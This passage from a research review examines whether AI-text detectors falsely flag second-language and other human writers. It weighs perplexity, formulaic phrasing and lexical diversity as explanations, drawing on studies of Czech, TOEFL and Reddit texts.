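| RobeCzech, with added noise | 32.6% | 37.7% | 75.9% | 66.2% |
| Plagramme | 2.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 3.5% |

A formatting character explains why the first version of RobeCzech flagged 47.6% of learners' essays but only 28.4% of native pupils', a gap that resembles the bias the Stanford study describes. The native pupils' essays contained non-breaking spaces, which look like ordinary spaces on the page, and the detector treated them as a sign of human writing. When the researchers replaced them with ordinary spaces, the native pupils' false positive rate rose to 57.6%, above the learners' rate. The researchers then trained a new version on texts with random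 characters and spacing, so that it would rely less on such incidental features. It flagged native pupils slightly more often than learners.

The researchers conclude that no detector was systematically biased against second-language writers. This conclusion is fair for the learners but less secure for the proficient writers. The first version of RobeCzech flagged 26 of the proficient writers' 29 essays but only 18 of the 29 by native writers, and non-breaking spaces cannot explain this gap because those essays did not contain any. With added noise, the gap shrank to about three essays, which could easily be chance. Both versions were also too inaccurate on essays to be used to judge students. Plagramme is the more realistic test, but its low error rates are less surprising because the researchers chose it partly for doing well on their documents.

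They then checked whether the detectors' scores were correlated with surprisal. Machine texts tend to have low surprisal and high detector scores, so pooling them with human texts would produce a correlation even if a detector didn't use surprisal. The researchers therefore calculated the correlation separately for human and machine texts. As expected, more predictable texts tended to get higher scores, but the correlation was on average no stronger than 0.2 for any detector. A correlation of 0.2 means that surprisal accounts for about 4% of the variation in scores.

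For the word-based classifier, this probably understates the connection. It flagged 6% to 9% of the two groups of essays with the highest surprisal, 24% of the two groups with lower surprisal and 80% of thesis abstracts, which had the lowest surprisal of all. It flagged only 9% of Wikipedia articles, though their surprisal was almost as low as that of the abstracts. Plagramme shows no such pattern, with false positive rates between 0% and 6% for every group of texts from before ChatGPT.

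### The Stanford essays, two years later

The Czech results could be specific to Czech, so the researchers also ran Plagramme on the original English essays. It flagged 21 of the 91 TOEFL essays (23.1%) and none of the eighth-grade essays. This is much better than the 2023 results, but the gap between the two groups is still large.

Perplexity does not explain the difference. If low surprisal were the reason for the flags, Plagramme should mainly have flagged the most predictable TOEFL essays, because surprisal varies almost as much among those essays as it differs, on average, between the two groups. But within each group, the correlation between surprisal and Plagramme's score was between 0 and 0.04.

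Something else must separate the 21 flagged essays from the rest, and the study does not identify it. The TOEFL essays may contain stock phrases that candidates learn for the exam, or the exam's set questions may lead candidates to the same arguments a model would give. The eighth-grade essays may instead contain something that reliably marks them as human, perhaps children's misspellings, as the non-breaking spaces did in Czech. Plagramme would then be flagging eighth-graders unusually rarely, and a comparison with adult native speakers might show a smaller gap.

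Text length may also explain the flagging. Turnitin reports no significant gap between first- and second-language writers for submissions that meet its minimum word count, but it found a significant gap for texts under 300 words, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated*. Turnitin was assessing its own product. Still, exam essays are often short, so any repeat of the Stanford comparison should match the groups for length.

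GPTZero, whose detector was among the original seven, says that its version 5.0 flagged none of the 91 TOEFL essays and none of 10,402 other student essays, some by second-language writers. The TOEFL essays have been public since 2023, so developers have had time to adjust their detectors to them. The result also means little without knowing what share of machine-written essays the same version catches. It does suggest that a detector can avoid flagging these essays, however predictable they are.

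### The same manuscript before and after editing

Differences in topic or task can always confound comparisons between groups of writers. Park and colleagues avoid this by comparing each manuscript with its edited version, so the author and the content stay the same. Editing by a person made the wording slightly more predictable, so it should raise detectors' scores if they all treated low perplexity as machine-like. It should hardly affect the scores if these depended only on who or what had written the text.

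Neither happened. The table shows the share of documents from before ChatGPT that five of the 13 detectors flagged.

| Detector | Type | Before editing | After editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT | Likelihood-based | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| LastDE+ | Likelihood-based | 19.9% | 27.3% |
| OpenAI's GPT-2 classifier | Trained classifier | 93.1% | 93.9% |
| RADAR | Trained classifier | 88.3% | 86.4% |
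| MAGE | Trained classifier | 16.7% | 7.6% |

Fast-DetectGPT and LastDE+ moved as the perplexity explanation predicts. MAGE and RADAR moved the other way, and the effect on MAGE grew with the amount of editing. On a scale from 0 to 1, its machine score fell by 0.03 in the fifth of documents with the fewest changes and by 0.21 in the fifth with the most. Whatever MAGE had learned to associate with machines, the editors were removing it. (Elsewhere the paper gives somewhat different rates for the same period, such as a fall from 21.9% to 8.9% for MAGE, but all five detectors move in the same direction in both sets.)

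This is hard to reconcile with *Amplifying, Not Learning*, which concluded that trained classifiers mostly detect how typical a text is. Editing made these manuscripts more typical, at least to a language model, yet two of the three trained classifiers became less likely to flag them. What counts as typical for these classifiers may be different because it depends on the texts they were trained on. Awkward or repetitive phrasing could look machine-like to a classifier trained on the output of older, clumsier models.

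The changes in score are more informative than the false positive rates. Park and colleagues converted every output to a scale from 0 to 1 and flagged anything above 0.5. For the detector that rescales average surprisal, this meant flagging text with a surprisal below 5, or a perplexity below about 148 with natural logarithms. None of the human-written groups in the Czech study averaged above 3.5, so almost any competent prose would be flagged. That is probably why this detector flagged nearly every manuscript.

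Binoculars' near-zero false positive rate may also be misleading. The paper's conversion gives a higher machine score to a higher ratio, but in the original method a low ratio indicates machine text. Unless the researchers had already inverted the ratio, we can learn little from the result about how Binoculars treats second-language writers.

The study has no manuscripts by native speakers, so it cannot show whether detectors flag second-language writers more often than others. Its 135,389 pairs include 3,531 pieces of TOEFL writing that could be compared with the Stanford essays, but the published rates pool them with everything else. Wordvice, which supplied the data and employs one of the three authors, sells human editing and so has an interest in how detectors treat edited text. Readers also have to trust the company that its editors followed the rule against AI rewriting, though this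 is a minor concern for documents from before ChatGPT.

### A group flagged more often without lower perplexity

Autistic writers have also complained that detectors and readers mistake their work for a machine's. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* tests this by running about 60,000 Reddit posts through OpenAI's GPT-2 classifier. The researchers compared posts from 13 forums for autistic people with posts from 12 general forums where people also tell long personal stories. They call the groups "likely-autistic" and "general-Reddit" because they could not confirm anyone's diagnosis.

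The classifier flagged 1.9% of the likely-autistic posts and 1.5% of the others. The likely-autistic posts were shorter on average, and shorter posts drew more flags, so the researchers repeated the test on about 33,000 posts cut to exactly 300 words. A small but statistically significant gap remained, with 1.7% of the likely-autistic posts flagged and 1.2% of the others.

Perplexity cannot explain the gap, because it was about the same in both groups and, if anything, slightly higher in the likely-autistic posts. In the first test, posts with lower perplexity were more likely to get a high machine score. Once all the posts had the same length, perplexity no longer predicted the scores, but being in the likely-autistic group still did. Length may therefore partly explain the earlier link with perplexity. A study of second-language writers that compares texts of different lengths could easily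 mistake an effect of length for an effect of perplexity.

The researchers suggest that autistic writing may combine two opposite tendencies, since clinicians describe it as repetitive and formulaic but also idiosyncratic, with unusual words and phrases. These could cancel out in an average such as perplexity, as safe vocabulary and frequent errors can in a learner's writing. But the forums also differ in topic, and the classifier may have reacted to subjects that autistic people discuss more often. The study used one old detector and did not look at second-language writers, so it is mainly a counterexample, showing that a detector can flag one group more often than another when their perplexity is similar.

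This classifier's results also vary widely between studies. It flagged fewer than 2% of Reddit posts, at least 48% of the Stanford TOEFL essays and about 93% of Wordvice's manuscripts, though all three sets of text were mostly or entirely written by humans. Casual posts differ greatly from academic prose, but the gap is so large that researchers should also check whether each team interpreted the classifier's output in the same way. Either way, a false positive rate for one kind of writing is a poor guide to the rate for another.

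### Which premises survive

The premise that second-language writers produce text with lower perplexity holds up for English exam essays, although the direct comparison is with children. For English academic writing, the evidence is weak and mixed. The conference abstracts give the premise some support, but the edited manuscripts suggest that uncorrected errors raise perplexity. In Czech, the premise is false for learners, and the small sample of proficient writers does not support it either.

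The premise that detectors flag low-perplexity text is true of tools that score raw likelihood, and it probably held for several of the seven detectors in the Stanford study. Fast-DetectGPT and LastDE+ also roughly fit this premise when an editor smooths a manuscript. Plagramme does not fit it in either language, and MAGE and RADAR respond to editing in the opposite way. Companies rarely publish how their detectors work, so we don't know whether the premise holds for most commercial products.

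Low perplexity is therefore a good explanation for at least some of the flagging of English exam essays in early 2023, but it is a poor general explanation of why detectors flag second-language writers. Plagramme's scores barely correlated with perplexity, yet it still flagged almost a quarter of the TOEFL essays, so removing perplexity from a detector may not remove the bias.

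## Formulaic phrasing in learner, school-taught and machine writing

Stock phrases, unlike perplexity, might explain why Plagramme flagged 21 of the 91 Stanford TOEFL essays. Exam candidates often prepare phrases in advance, and language models also repeat certain phrases. A detector trained to recognise the models' phrases could flag a candidate who used the same ones. How likely this is depends on which phrases each group repeats.

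The everyday term "stock phrase" covers several things that linguists count separately. A formulaic sequence is a string of words that a writer uses as a ready-made unit, such as "on the other hand". Nobody can tell from a text whether the writer produced a phrase whole or built it word by word, so researchers usually count collocations or lexical bundles, which are easier to identify. A collocation is a pair of words that occur together more often than their separate frequencies would predict, such as "bated breath". A lexical bundle is a string of words that recurs often in a body of texts, even if it is not a complete phrase, such as "the role of".

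A syntactic template is a repeated pattern of word classes. *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text* (Shaib, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "a romantic comedy about a corporate executive" and "a humorous insight into the perceived class". The two phrases share only the word "a", but both follow the pattern article, adjective, noun, preposition, article, adjective, noun.

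### How researchers count formulas

Bundles are the simplest to count. A program records every string of, for example, three words in a corpus (a collection of texts for research) and keeps the frequent ones. Researchers usually also require a string to appear in several different texts, which excludes phrases that only one author repeats. For templates, software first labels every word with its part of speech, and the program then counts strings of labels.

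Collocations need more care, because a plain count of word pairs would put "of the" at the top of every list. Researchers therefore compare the number of times a pair occurs with the number they would expect if words fell in random order:

expected = (count of first word × count of second word) / number of words in the corpus

Two measures then summarise the comparison:

mutual information (MI) = log₂(observed / expected)

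t-score = (observed − expected) / √observed

MI is based on a ratio, so it measures how strongly two words are associated. The t-score divides a difference by a rough estimate of how much the count would vary by chance. It measures the evidence that the pair is more than a coincidence, and frequent pairs provide more evidence. The table uses invented counts for a corpus of 100 million words.

| Pair | Count of first word | Count of second word | Observed together | Expected | MI | t-score |
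|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bated breath | 60 | 5,000 | 50 | 0.003 | 14.0 | 7.1 |
| good example | 80,000 | 40,000 | 800 | 32 | 4.6 | 27.2 |
| in a | 2,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 44,000 | 40,000 | 0.1 | 19.1 |

"In a" occurs only 10% more often than chance predicts, so its MI is close to zero, but its t-score is high because the pair is so common. In *The use of collocations by intermediate vs. advanced non-native writers*, Granger and Bestgen (2014) count a pair as a strong collocation if its MI is at least 7 or its t-score is at least 10. "Bated breath" meets only the MI threshold, and "good example" meets only the t-score threshold.

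MI and t-score would differ even for words that always occur together. If such a pair occurred 5 times in the corpus, its MI would be about 24 and its t-score about 2. If it occurred 5,000 times, its MI would fall to about 14 and its t-score would rise to about 71. MI can therefore give very high scores to accidental pairs of rare words, so Granger and Bestgen leave out pairs that occur fewer than five times in their reference corpus.

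MI is also the number of bits by which the first word of a pair lowers the surprisal of the second, for a model that knows only these counts. On its own, "breath" has a surprisal of 14.3 bits, but after "bated" it has only 0.3. "Example" falls much less, from 11.3 bits to 6.6 after "good". A writer who uses many high-MI pairs therefore produces many second words that a reader or a language model can predict almost with certainty. But the first words tend to be rare, so the pair as a whole can still be more surprising. "Bated breath" has a total surprisal of 20.9 bits, compared with 16.9 for "good example".

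### What learners repeat and what they leave out

Ready-made phrases save effort. To explain how native speakers manage to be fluent, Andrew Pawley and Frances Syder argued in 1983 that memorised sequences "need little encoding work" and leave the speaker free to attend to other things (quoted in Granger and Bestgen). Learners have even more to attend to, since they may have to think about spelling and verb endings as well as the argument.

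Copying phrases also protects learners from mistakes, because a phrase taken whole from a textbook is almost certainly correct, while one they assemble themselves may not be. Angela Hasselgren, who studied Norwegian students of English in the 1990s, called the familiar words that learners cling to "lexical teddy bears", a name that suits phrases just as well.

Exams are another reason for formulaic phrasing. Candidates have little time and do not know the question in advance, but they can prepare "firstly", "on the other hand" and "in conclusion" for almost any question. These phrases also make an essay's structure easy for an examiner to see.

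Some linguists have nevertheless argued that learners use too few formulas. Durrant and Schmitt (2009), in *To what extent do native and non-native writers make use of collocations?*, quote Göran Kjellmer's view that learners build with "individual bricks, rather than prefabricated sections". Alison Wray suggested in 2002 that adult learners concentrate on single words from the start and pick up set phrases later, with conscious effort. Li and Schmitt, in *The Development of Collocation Use in Academic Texts by Advanced L2 Learners*, summarise research in which learners relied heavily on creativity and produced expressions that native speakers do not use.

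Both descriptions are partly right. Durrant and Schmitt found that non-native writers relied heavily on frequent collocations, such as "good example", but underused rarer ones whose words are more strongly tied to each other, such as "preconceived notions". They compared 48 texts by native writers of English with 48 by non-native writers, most of whom spoke Mandarin, Turkish or Bulgarian. From these texts they extracted 10,839 pairs, each made up of a noun and the adjective or noun directly before it, and looked up each pair in the 100-million-word British National Corpus. They also analysed each text separately, because a pooled figure can hide large differences between writers.

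Half of the native texts in the comparison came from a current affairs magazine and two newspapers, while students wrote all the non-native ones. Some of the gap may therefore reflect the difference between professional writers and students.

Granger and Bestgen avoided this problem by comparing learners with one another. They used 223 argumentative essays by speakers of French, German and Spanish, which raters placed on the CEFR scale. The 128 intermediate essays (B1 and B2) and the 95 advanced ones (C1 and C2) had similar numbers of word pairs per thousand words. But the intermediate writers used more frequent collocations, such as "hard work", and fewer rare, strongly associated ones, such as "immortal souls". The raters judged each writer's level from the same essays, so good use of collocations may have helped put an essay in the advanced group. Still, the result fits Durrant and Schmitt's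 suggestion that learners pick up frequent collocations quickly and rarer ones later.

Some repetition in learners' essays comes from the essay questions. The most common adjective-noun pair in the 223 essays was "military service", with 80 occurrences, and the list also includes "more equal" and "animal farm", presumably because one question quoted George Orwell. The second most common pair was "other hand", with 65 occurrences. Unlike "military service", it could appear in an essay on any subject, and is the kind of phrase that might matter to a detector.

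These findings also mean that learners' formulaic writing need not have lower perplexity than native writing. Learners repeat pairs of common words, which lowers surprisal, but they use fewer pairs whose second word is almost certain, which raises it. Together, these habits could raise or lower the perplexity of a whole essay.

### Templates and bundles in model text

The learners' reasons for using formulas do not apply to a language model. A familiar phrase saves it no computation, because producing "hand" after "on the other" takes about as much as producing any other word. Models repeat phrases for the same reasons that their wording is predictable in general, including next-token training and preference training.

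Shaib and colleagues measured how far this repetition extends to sentence patterns. They had nine models summarise film reviews, news articles and medical evidence, and looked for the most frequent sequences of six word classes in each set of summaries. The table compares the results with those for human-written summaries.

| Material | Human summaries with at least one template | Model summaries with at least one (average) | Templates per 100 words, human | Templates per 100 words, models |
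|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 46% | 95% | 4.0 | 4.1 to 15.1 |
| News | 36% | 90% | 1.3 | 2.4 to 4.2 |
| Medical evidence | 83% | 88% | 4.9 | 1.1 to 5.2 |

The models look far more repetitive than people when measured by the share of summaries that contain a template, partly because a longer text has more chances to include one. When templates are counted per 100 words, several models are close to the human level on film reviews. GPT-4o, for example, produced 4.1, against 4.0 for people. On news, every model still used more templates per 100 words than the human writers.

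The medical summaries reversed the pattern. They were systematic reviews, which combine the results of many trials in a conventional format, and the human writers used more templates per 100 words than seven of the nine models. GPT-4o used less than a quarter as many as the humans. A detector that treated templates as a sign of machine writing would therefore be least fair to people who write in a standardised format, whatever their first language. Shaib and colleagues do not propose using templates for detection.

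The templates do not depend on the model choosing likely words. Varying temperature and top-p for one model, OLMo-7B, made its wording more varied, but the share of its film summaries with a template stayed between 96% and 98%.

OLMo's developers had published its training data, so Shaib and colleagues could look for the source of the patterns. They listed the 50,000 most common sequences of six word classes in a 10-billion-token sample of the data. About 75% of the model's templates were on the list, compared with 34% of other sequences. The model had also learned the templates very early. In the first saved copy, after 4 billion tokens of training, strings matching a template had a perplexity of about 200, compared with about 500 for other strings. Training on human preferences comes much later, so it cannot have created these patterns. They are mostly common English sentence patterns that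 the model uses even more than people do.

Those models are now at least two years old. A more recent study, *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (Miletić and Falk, 2026), found that some syntactic constructions also become more common when a model only edits a text. The researchers asked GPT-3.5 to improve 3,000 passages that scientists had published before ChatGPT was released, using requests that colleagues and students said they often made. GPT-3.5 is an old model too, but this set-up is closer to how many people use models.

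Lexical bundles give a different result from templates. *Does ChatGPT argue like students?* (Jiang and Hyland, 2024) compared three-word bundles in 145 essays by British students (78,060 words) and 145 by ChatGPT (72,819 words). ChatGPT used fewer bundles, so its essays were less formulaic by this measure. *Rethinking AI in Writing Pedagogy* (Hyland, 2026) reviews this study and four later ones on the same essays.

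Jiang and Hyland nevertheless describe ChatGPT's bundles as "more rigid and formulaic", partly because they had a higher type/token ratio, which is the number of different bundles divided by the total number. This inference is puzzling, since a higher ratio normally means less repetition. The difference in the kinds of bundles used is more convincing evidence. ChatGPT preferred bundles built around nouns and prepositions, such as "the role of", while students more often used parts of clauses, such as "it is important to note". That last phrase was more typical of the students in this study, although many readers now take it as a sign of ChatGPT.

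ChatGPT also relied heavily on "moreover", "in addition" and announcements such as "this essay will". The students linked ideas in more ways, including by changing topic and rephrasing, and they added personal asides, which ChatGPT almost never did. The prompts may explain part of this difference. In one, ChatGPT had to act as a "competent university-student writer" and produce 16 persuasive essays on transport, which is likely to produce conventional school essays. The students were also native speakers, so we can't tell from this comparison whether second-language writers are closer to ChatGPT.

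### Ornate English learned at school

Learners' favourite collocations consist mostly of common words, but many of the words that models favour are more formal. Miletić and Falk compared about 37,000 papers on language technology from before and after the release of ChatGPT. Plain words such as "use", "good" and "then" became less common, while "utilize", "comprehensive" and "subsequently" became more common. Published papers can change for many reasons, but passages that GPT-3.5 edited showed similar changes, with longer and more complex words than the originals.

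Someone who learned formal English at school may therefore sound like a language model. Marcus Olang', the Kenyan blogger whose proposal reminded a reader of ChatGPT, made this argument in a 2025 essay whose full title ends "ChatGPT Writes Like Me".

Kenyan pupils and ChatGPT could write alike because they learned from similar sources, without either having to influence the other. Models learn from large amounts of edited, formal prose, and schools that teach formal English give pupils similar prose to imitate. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on personal testimony, and none of the studies here measured phrases in Kenyan school essays.

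Ornate wording may also affect detectors and human readers differently. In the Stanford study, detectors flagged the TOEFL essays far less often after ChatGPT had enriched their vocabulary, so a likelihood-based detector might be less likely to flag Olang's prose than a beginner's. A reader who has seen a lot of ChatGPT's output may find Olang's prose more suspicious, so teachers and clients may treat a group unfairly even when detectors don't.

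### The dispute over "delve"

The best-known ornate word is "delve". Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, looked for words like it in 26.7 million abstracts from PubMed, a database of mainly biomedical research. They listed words that had become much more common between 2020 and 2024 and removed those with an obvious cause, such as "omicron". ChatGPT used 21 of the remaining 50 words more than human authors did when it wrote abstracts for the same papers. "Delves" had risen from 0.2 to 14.4 occurrences per million words in PubMed, and ChatGPT's abstracts had 183 per million.

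The words that models overuse can change quickly. In abstracts by the later GPT-4o mini, "delves" fell to 23 per million, but "underscores" rose from 60 to 1,049. A list of words overused by one model may be of little use for detecting text from the next.

Juzek and Ward discuss an explanation for models' frequent use of "delve" that the journalist Alex Hern suggested in *The Guardian* in 2024. AI companies often hire people in Africa and elsewhere in the Global South to judge models' answers, and "delve" may be more common in the English that some of these people use, such as Nigerian English. If they preferred answers that sounded natural to them, preference training could have made models use the word more often with all users. Readers who treat "delve" as a sign of machine writing might then wrongly conclude that Nigerians had not written their own work.

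Annotators' variety of English can explain a model's use of a word only if the word is more common in that variety, the annotators prefer it, and their preference changed the model. Juzek and Ward tested the first condition in the International Corpus of English, which has samples from many countries, and found no sign that the 21 words they checked were especially common in any one variety.

That result is only limited evidence against the Nigerian explanation, because most samples in the corpus have only about a million words. In Juzek and Ward's figures for Wikipedia and for a large corpus of mainly news text, "delve" occurs one or two times per million words. If Nigerians used it twice as often, a sample of a million words would contain perhaps three or four examples, too few to distinguish from chance, though the corpus could reveal a very large difference.

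Juzek and Ward asked 201 people in India which of two versions of an abstract they preferred, one with several of the 21 words or one with none. Participants showed no significant preference overall, but they tended to choose the other version when "delve" appeared in the first sentence, possibly because they already associated the word with ChatGPT. If so, the experiment was too late to measure what annotators liked before people made that association. Another weakness was that ChatGPT had to work the words into abstracts where they did not always fit.

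In a follow-up, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) gave the first halves of 9,853 abstracts to two versions of Llama 3.2, one before and one after instruction and preference training, and had each version continue them. "Nuanced" rose from 0.6 occurrences per million words in the earlier version to 51 in the later one. "Firstly" rose from 2.4 to 119 and "secondly" from 6 to 103. Of the 814 words that the later version used significantly more, all but one were also more common in its text than in the human originals. This model therefore acquired much of its distinctive vocabulary at some stage after basic training in text prediction, whereas the syntactic templates in OLMo came from the text-prediction stage.

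The comparison cannot separate preference training from the other changes between the two versions, so Juzek and Ward also ran an experiment. They recruited 400 people, 90% of them from Africa and the rest from Southeast Asia, and showed them pairs of model-written abstracts of about the same length. One abstract in each pair had many of the words that the later Llama favoured, and the other had few. After the researchers removed careless participants, 52.4% of the remaining 4,039 ratings favoured the abstract with more of these words.

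They report this preference as highly significant, but the evidence is weaker. Their main test treats the ratings as independent, although each person rated up to 20 of the same 30 pairs. A second analysis allows for differences between people and pairs, but it compares the average preference with zero instead of 50%, the rate random choices would produce. Comparing the same figures with 50% gives a p-value of about 0.13, so the preference could easily be due to chance.

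Even a clear preference would not have settled the argument about African English, because the experiment had no participants from Britain or the United States, who might have made the same choices. It also left out abstracts with "delve" and other notorious words. Juzek and Ward say that age, dialect or the task could explain the result. For example, annotators who have to read unfamiliar text quickly may take an impressive word as a sign of quality wherever they live.

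The idea that annotators' English gave the models "delve" is therefore still a conjecture. The evidence that later training changed a model's vocabulary is stronger than the evidence that it did so through any particular dialect. Olang's argument does not depend on this conjecture, because models could have picked up formal school English from their training texts alone.

### Shared phrases or a shared habit

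Zhang and Crosthwaite (2025), in *More human than human?*, compared model text with second-language writing. They took 30 argumentative essays by B2 to C1 level students at an Australian university and asked ChatGPT-3.5 for an academic text on each topic. ChatGPT used more formal and complex vocabulary suited to technical subjects. The students wrote more about personal and social issues and used more varied words. These differences are evidence against the idea that ChatGPT and second-language writers draw on the same small stock of language.

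The study provides little evidence about linking phrases, however. Before counting, the researchers removed grammatical words such as "the" and "of", so a formula like "on the other hand" could not appear in the results. They also examined only the 20 most frequent words and the 20 most frequent collocations in each set, which probably depend heavily on the essays' topics. ChatGPT was asked for an "academic text", with no mention of an argument, which may be why its essays were less personal.

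Learner, school-taught and machine writing are most likely to overlap in their linking phrases. Learners wrote "on the other hand" often enough to make "other hand" their second most common pair of adjective and noun. ChatGPT relied on "moreover" and "in addition", and Llama began using "firstly" and "secondly" in later training. Cambridge University Press & Assessment's *Does ChatGPT make the grade?* lists overuse of words like "however" among the features of essays that students wrote with ChatGPT's help, although the sample was small. These phrases are standard in essay teaching, so a student taught to signpost every paragraph may well use the same ones as a model. But the counts come from different kinds of text, and no study here counted the same phrases in all three groups.

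Outside these linking phrases, the evidence suggests that learners, school-taught writers and models all rely on formulas, but different ones. Learners rely on frequent collocations such as "hard work". Olang's account of school English and the studies of model text both describe a more ornate vocabulary, but so far researchers have systematically counted only the models' words. Models also favour noun-based bundles that native students use less. Heavy use of formulas is therefore weak evidence about who wrote a text, though the particular formulas may be more informative.

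Forensic linguists already use this distinction with human authors. Mikros describes a theory in which people store language as chunks, which vary from person to person because their experience of language differs. In the Unabomber case, twelve expressions, including "at any rate" and "presumably", linked the bomber's manifesto to other writing by Ted Kaczynski. Most would be unremarkable alone, but the combination was distinctive. A detector might similarly avoid some false accusations by looking at combinations and giving little weight to "moreover" or "in addition" alone.

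Researchers could test whether exam phrases contributed to the flags on the TOEFL essays by removing or replacing the linking phrases in the 91 essays, changing nothing else, and running Plagramme again. If the 21 flagged essays kept their scores, linking phrases would be an unlikely cause. If the scores fell, researchers would need to make the same changes to essays by first-language writers, to see whether the detector penalises only second-language candidates or anyone who has prepared for an exam.

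## Lexical variety within one text and across many

An essay can be full of stock phrases and still use many different words, so vocabulary needs its own measurements. The usual argument about detectors is that second-language students and models both use fewer different words than other writers. But vocabulary can be narrow either because writers repeat words within a text or because many texts draw on the same words.

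### Type-token ratio and the effect of length

The simplest measure of lexical variety is the type-token ratio (TTR), the number of different words in a text (types) divided by the total number of words (tokens). Tokens here are whole words, not the word pieces that a language model processes.

TTR = number of types / number of tokens

"The dog saw the cat and the cat ran" has nine tokens but only six types, because "the" occurs three times and "cat" twice. Its type-token ratio (TTR) is therefore 6/9, or 0.67.

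If the writer adds "The dog ran after the cat", the text has 15 tokens but only one new type, "after", and the TTR falls to 7/15, or 0.47. The TTR tends to fall as any text gets longer, because writers repeat words like "the" and the words for their subject. The TTR of a 500-word essay therefore can't be compared with that of a 250-word essay. *TRIDENT and SHAKTI* (2026), a study of Hindi, reports that most models' texts had more different words than human texts but a lower TTR. Those models' texts must have been longer, so their lower TTR does not show that the models had a poorer vocabulary.

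The moving-average type-token ratio (MATTR) avoids this problem by measuring every TTR over the same number of words. A program calculates the TTR of words 1 to 50, then of words 2 to 51, and so on to the end, and averages the results. With a window of five words instead of 50, the nine-word sentence has five windows, which contain 4, 5, 4, 3 and 4 types, so its MATTR is 0.8.

The measure of textual lexical diversity (MTLD) is roughly the average number of words a writer uses before repetition lowers the TTR to a threshold, usually 0.72. The program updates the TTR after every word and starts again each time it reaches the threshold. In the nine-word sentence, this happens at the seventh word, the third "the". A 340-word essay that reaches the threshold five times has an MTLD of 68. The full method also allows for an unfinished stretch at the end, and averages a forward and a backward reading.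 Herbold, Hautli-Janisz and colleagues (2023), in *A large-scale comparison of human-written versus ChatGPT-generated essays*, chose MTLD because their human and ChatGPT essays differed in length.

These corrections can hide repetition across a text. MATTR measures variety over short stretches, so it can miss a writer's use of the same words in every paragraph. A text that repeated the same 50 different words ten times in the same order would have a MATTR of 1, the maximum, although its TTR would be only 0.1.

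### Variety, sophistication and density

Lexical sophistication and lexical density are easy to confuse with variety. Sophistication is the share of rare or advanced words, and density is the share of content words, such as nouns and verbs, as opposed to function words like "the" and "and". Changing "dog" to "schnauzer" in the nine-word sentence would make it more sophisticated without changing its TTR (0.67) or its density (five words out of nine).

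Vocabulary can become more sophisticated while becoming less varied. When Miletić and Falk had GPT-3.5 improve scientists' passages, the new versions used longer, more complex words but had less lexical variety than the originals. A reader might find such a passage richer even though it repeats words more often.

*ArguGPT* (2023) compares essays by learners of English at three score levels with essays by GPT models. Two of the models, text-davinci-003 and gpt-3.5-turbo, used a larger share of content words than the learners did. In one of the learner collections, even the high-scoring essays had less sophisticated vocabulary than the essays by gpt-3.5-turbo.

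Lexical density may also be more useful to a detector than variety. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* cites El Attar and colleagues (2026), who tested 284 features across 27 models and ten subject areas and found that only measures of lexical density remained stable. If models generally use more content words than learners do, a detector that relied on density should be less likely to mistake a learner's essay for a model's.

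### Repetition within a text and between texts

Suppose that two groups of three people each write a four-word text.

| Group | Texts | TTR of each text | TTR of the three texts pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | "Rain fell all night", written by all three people | 1.0 | 0.33 |
| B | "Birds call, birds answer"; "Rain, rain, go away"; "Slowly, slowly it sank" | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Nobody in group A repeats a word, so each text scores 1.0, but the three texts together have only four types in 12 tokens. Everyone in group B repeats one word, but no word appears in more than one text, so the pooled texts have nine types in 12 tokens. Group A therefore has more variety within each text but less across the whole group. A teacher who saw only one text from group A could not know that the other two were identical.

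Model text may use more varied words than human text within a single document but a smaller vocabulary across many. *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025) reports that model documents had a higher average type-token ratio (distinct words divided by total words) than human documents in every dataset it tested. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) found that people used a larger vocabulary than models across whole collections of texts. The two studies used different material, so they don't show that the same model does both.

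### Exam essays by ChatGPT and by 240 people

The Stanford study compared TOEFL essays with essays by American children on other subjects. *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?* (Kendro, Maloney and Jarvis, 2025) made a fairer comparison by using the same TOEFL question for every text. The question was whether broad knowledge of many subjects is better than specialising in one, and the instructions called for at least 250 words.

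The human writers were 120 people who spoke English as a first language and 120 who spoke it as a second language. Each group had 30 people at each of four education levels: high school, bachelor's degree, master's degree and doctorate. Four versions of ChatGPT (3.5, 4, o4 mini and 4.5) each wrote 30 essays. The researchers measured six dimensions of lexical variety.

| Measure | What it captures | ChatGPT average | Human average |
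|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | Length in words | 465.5 | 273.0 |
| Abundance | Different words, counting forms such as "run" and "ran" as one | 249.3 | 131.0 |
| MATTR | Different words per 50-word window | 43.0 | 38.5 |
| Evenness | How equally the essay uses its different words | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Disparity | How many words share a meaning | 1.04 | 1.03 |
| Dispersion | Repetition of a word within 20 words (lower means more varied) | 6.9 | 16.4 |

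ChatGPT's essays counted as more varied on all six measures, and every difference was statistically significant, but some of the measures are better evidence than others. Volume is the length of the essay, and abundance grows with it. Disparity is higher when an essay has more synonyms. Kendro and colleagues count this as greater variety, but more synonyms could also mean that the words differ less in meaning.

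MATTR and dispersion provide the strongest evidence because they don't depend on text length and the differences are large. ChatGPT also repeated words less over whole essays. Its ratio of average abundance (distinct words) to average volume (total words) was 0.54, compared with 0.48 for people, even though longer texts normally have lower ratios.

The newer models were further from the human average. MATTR was 41.3 for ChatGPT-3.5, 44.2 for ChatGPT-4.5 and 45.0 for o4 mini, while the most varied human essay reached 43.5. A detector that treated low variety as a sign of machine writing would rate almost any of the human essays as more likely to be machine-written than a typical essay by the newer models.

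Kendro and colleagues found no significant difference among the eight human groups. Averaged over the four education levels, MATTR was 38.4 for first-language writers and 38.6 for second-language writers. With 120 essays from each of these two sets of writers, the study would almost certainly have detected a true difference of one word per window.

The researchers also trained classifiers on the four measures that do not depend on length. One distinguished ChatGPT's essays from human essays with 97% accuracy. Another, which had to tell first-language from second-language writers, was right only 44% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. (The numbers of essays reported for this second test add up to 270, though only 240 people took part, so the exact figure is uncertain.)

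### Who the second-language writers were

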